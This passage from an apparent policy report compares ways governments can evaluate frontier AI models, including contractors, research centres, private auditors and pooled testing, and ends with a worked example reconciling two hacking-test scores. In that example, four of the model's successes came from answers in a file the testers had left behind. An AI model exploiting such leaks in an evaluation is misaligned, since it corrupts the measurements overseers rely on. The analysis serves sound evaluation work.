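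Access has varied by company. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 only in September 2026, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that it had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release. The AI Office's power to demand a model had only just taken effect, so these cases reflect the companies' choices more than the law. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) warned in comments on the Commission's draft procedures that limited access makes evaluations less rigorous and their findings harder to trust. Hungary has since proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies, and the AI Office has used a European Commission *Call for participants* to ask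 experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

It is too early to judge the quality of the contractors' tests. But the EU's experience shows that a government using contractors can cover a wide range of risks for about a tenth of the cost of a full institute, though it will share its experts with other governments and have to wait for them at the start.

### Federally funded research centres

These American centres, run by universities or non-profits, work almost entirely for the government under long contracts. In October 2026 Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists that the Pentagon use the centres to test models' hacking skills. Government agencies would keep writing the classified benchmarks. When a developer volunteers a model, the Pentagon would assign it to a centre, which would run the tests in an isolated environment, keep full logs and send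 a classified report with its verdict. The director of the NSA would still make the final decision.

This arrangement would follow FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, in which outside assessors write a security report and officials decide whether to accept the risk. Only the testing would move outside the government. A director could still overrule a centre, but there would be a written record of the centre's findings, which would act as a check even though only people with security clearances could see it.

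The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which reprints the memo, suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, which isn't obviously cheaper than an institute. IFP's smaller plan would cost $26 million and cover basic tests of all the main risks, whereas Liu's centres would test only hacking.

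*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, also from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a new centre for the Commerce Department, arguing that the existing centres' AI work does not include comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, for example, which Liu suggests as a tester, works mainly on defence. Both proposals could be right, since the existing centres know hacking well but would need years to build up expertise in other subjects. Recent centres have taken about 12 to 18 months to set up.

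A centre can pay more than the civil service and gives researchers more freedom than a government office does. But critics have complained of mission creep and of agencies renewing centres' contracts without properly considering alternatives. When the Energy Department tightened its oversight, others complained of micromanagement. Politicians can also cut a centre's budget or stop its reports, as they can with an institute.

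### Licensed private auditors

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for a given type of failure, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete to find the best methods. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, promotes something closer to financial auditing, in which outsiders examine a company's records as well as its models. In Congress, the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would also introduce independent audits.

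Private auditors could see more than a public institute does. Companies already show confidential records to accountants under contract, and they may be more willing to open their records to a private firm than to a body that shares a building with their regulator. Auditors can also pay market salaries, and the companies they audit would cover the cost.

Outside auditors have an incentive to please the companies that hire them. In Gujarat, environmental auditors reported honestly only after someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them and rechecked their work. Governments can copy those rules, but they would still need testers to do the rechecking. If 20 companies or models need an audit each year and officials recheck a fifth, they have to repeat four audits.

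The threat of losing a licence may also be weak in a small market. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four firms remained to audit most large companies, and regulators have been reluctant to lose another. Fewer firms can test a frontier model than can audit a bank. According to Brundage and colleagues, the best current practice also reaches only the lowest of their four levels of assurance, so a licence today would certify fairly shallow work.

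Many of those who recommend private evaluators would profit from them. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "the backbone" of a better system. The company thinks the government could set up this system immediately, without new legislation. Scale sells evaluations, and Meta owns 49% of it. Princeton CITP reports similar arguments from Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, who criticised a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Clark's company would be a customer of the regulators he proposes.

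The advice to outsource comes largely from potential contractors, just as the advice to build an institute often comes from people who might work in one. A minister should notice these interests, but they don't make the arguments wrong. Scale itself wants government experts to choose the risks and interpret the results, though it would earn more by doing everything itself.

### Pooled testing for smaller states

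A country of five million people can't sensibly spend $84 million a year on testing models it doesn't build. If ten such countries shared a basic centre on IFP's smaller budget, each would pay about $2.6 million. The EU already does something like this for its 27 members, and its market is large enough that companies would lose a lot by refusing it access to their models.

The EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea also belong to a wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has run joint tests. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). These exercises help members agree on methods, but they aren't designed to judge a new model in the week before its release.

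Pooling is cheap, and it makes political interference harder because no single government controls the budget. But it is slow and does not solve the problem of access. The White House shut out AISI for weeks, so a smaller body without the UK's security ties to Washington could probably do no better. Countries that know how to make nuclear or chemical weapons will not share the most sensitive test questions either. A pooled centre is therefore best suited to testing released models, especially open-weight ones, which nobody can withhold. For many small states, those are also the models local attackers are most likely to use.

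### The staff that every option needs

Whichever arrangement a government chooses, it needs some staff of its own who can turn a minister's worry into a test that someone can run, repeat part of a contractor's work to check it, and read a test's records well enough to tell a real success from a lucky or dishonest one. American procurement rules reflect this need by requiring an agency that wants to sponsor a new research centre to show that it has enough expertise to judge the centre's work.

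A reasonable minimum team might be two specialists each in hacking, biology and chemistry, and model behaviour, four engineers to rerun tests, and two people who can explain the results to ministers. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, those twelve people would cost $4.2 million a year. They would be too few to find what a developer had missed, and a government would struggle to hire them on ordinary civil service pay. But without such a team, it cannot tell whether the evaluations it pays others to do are any good.

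### Two reports on the same model

Suppose a government has decided that a model needs extra safeguards if it can solve 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. A week before a new model's release, it receives two reports. An auditor hired by the developer found that the model solved 3 of 50 tasks (6%). A publicly funded research centre found that it solved 16 of 50 similar tasks (32%).

A minister with no technical staff might average the two figures, which gives 19%, just under the threshold. The minister might also believe the more famous organisation or choose the more convenient answer.

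The expert team would first check whether the gap could be due to chance. If the two testers had been measuring the same thing, a difference this large would arise only once or twice in a thousand cases, so they were probably measuring different things. The team would then compare the test settings, which AISI asks evaluators to report in its guidance. It would find that the auditor gave the model one attempt at each task, while the centre gave it ten and counted the task as solved if any attempt worked. That could explain the whole gap. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the model would solve about 46% of the tasks with ten attempts at each (1 − 0.94¹⁰). The centre's 32% is lower, probably because the model can't solve some tasks however many attempts it gets.

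Next, two team members spend a day reading the model's 16 successes in the centre's tests. In four of them, the model found the answer in a file that the testers had left behind by mistake. That leaves 12 genuine successes out of 50, or 24%. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 14% to 37%. To be confident that the true rate was above 20%, the team would need roughly 440 tasks at the same success rate, which is more than anyone can write and run in the days that remain.

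The decision therefore depends on which set-up is closer to a real attack. A real attacker can try ten times. A run at Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so ten attempts would cost less than $2,000. The centre's method is therefore the relevant one. Better tools or prompts could only raise the model's best score, so 24% is more likely to be too low than too high. The team advises the minister to treat the model as over the threshold and to say publicly that the evidence is thin. It also rewrites the threshold to specify the number of attempts, since the two testers had interpreted 20% differently.
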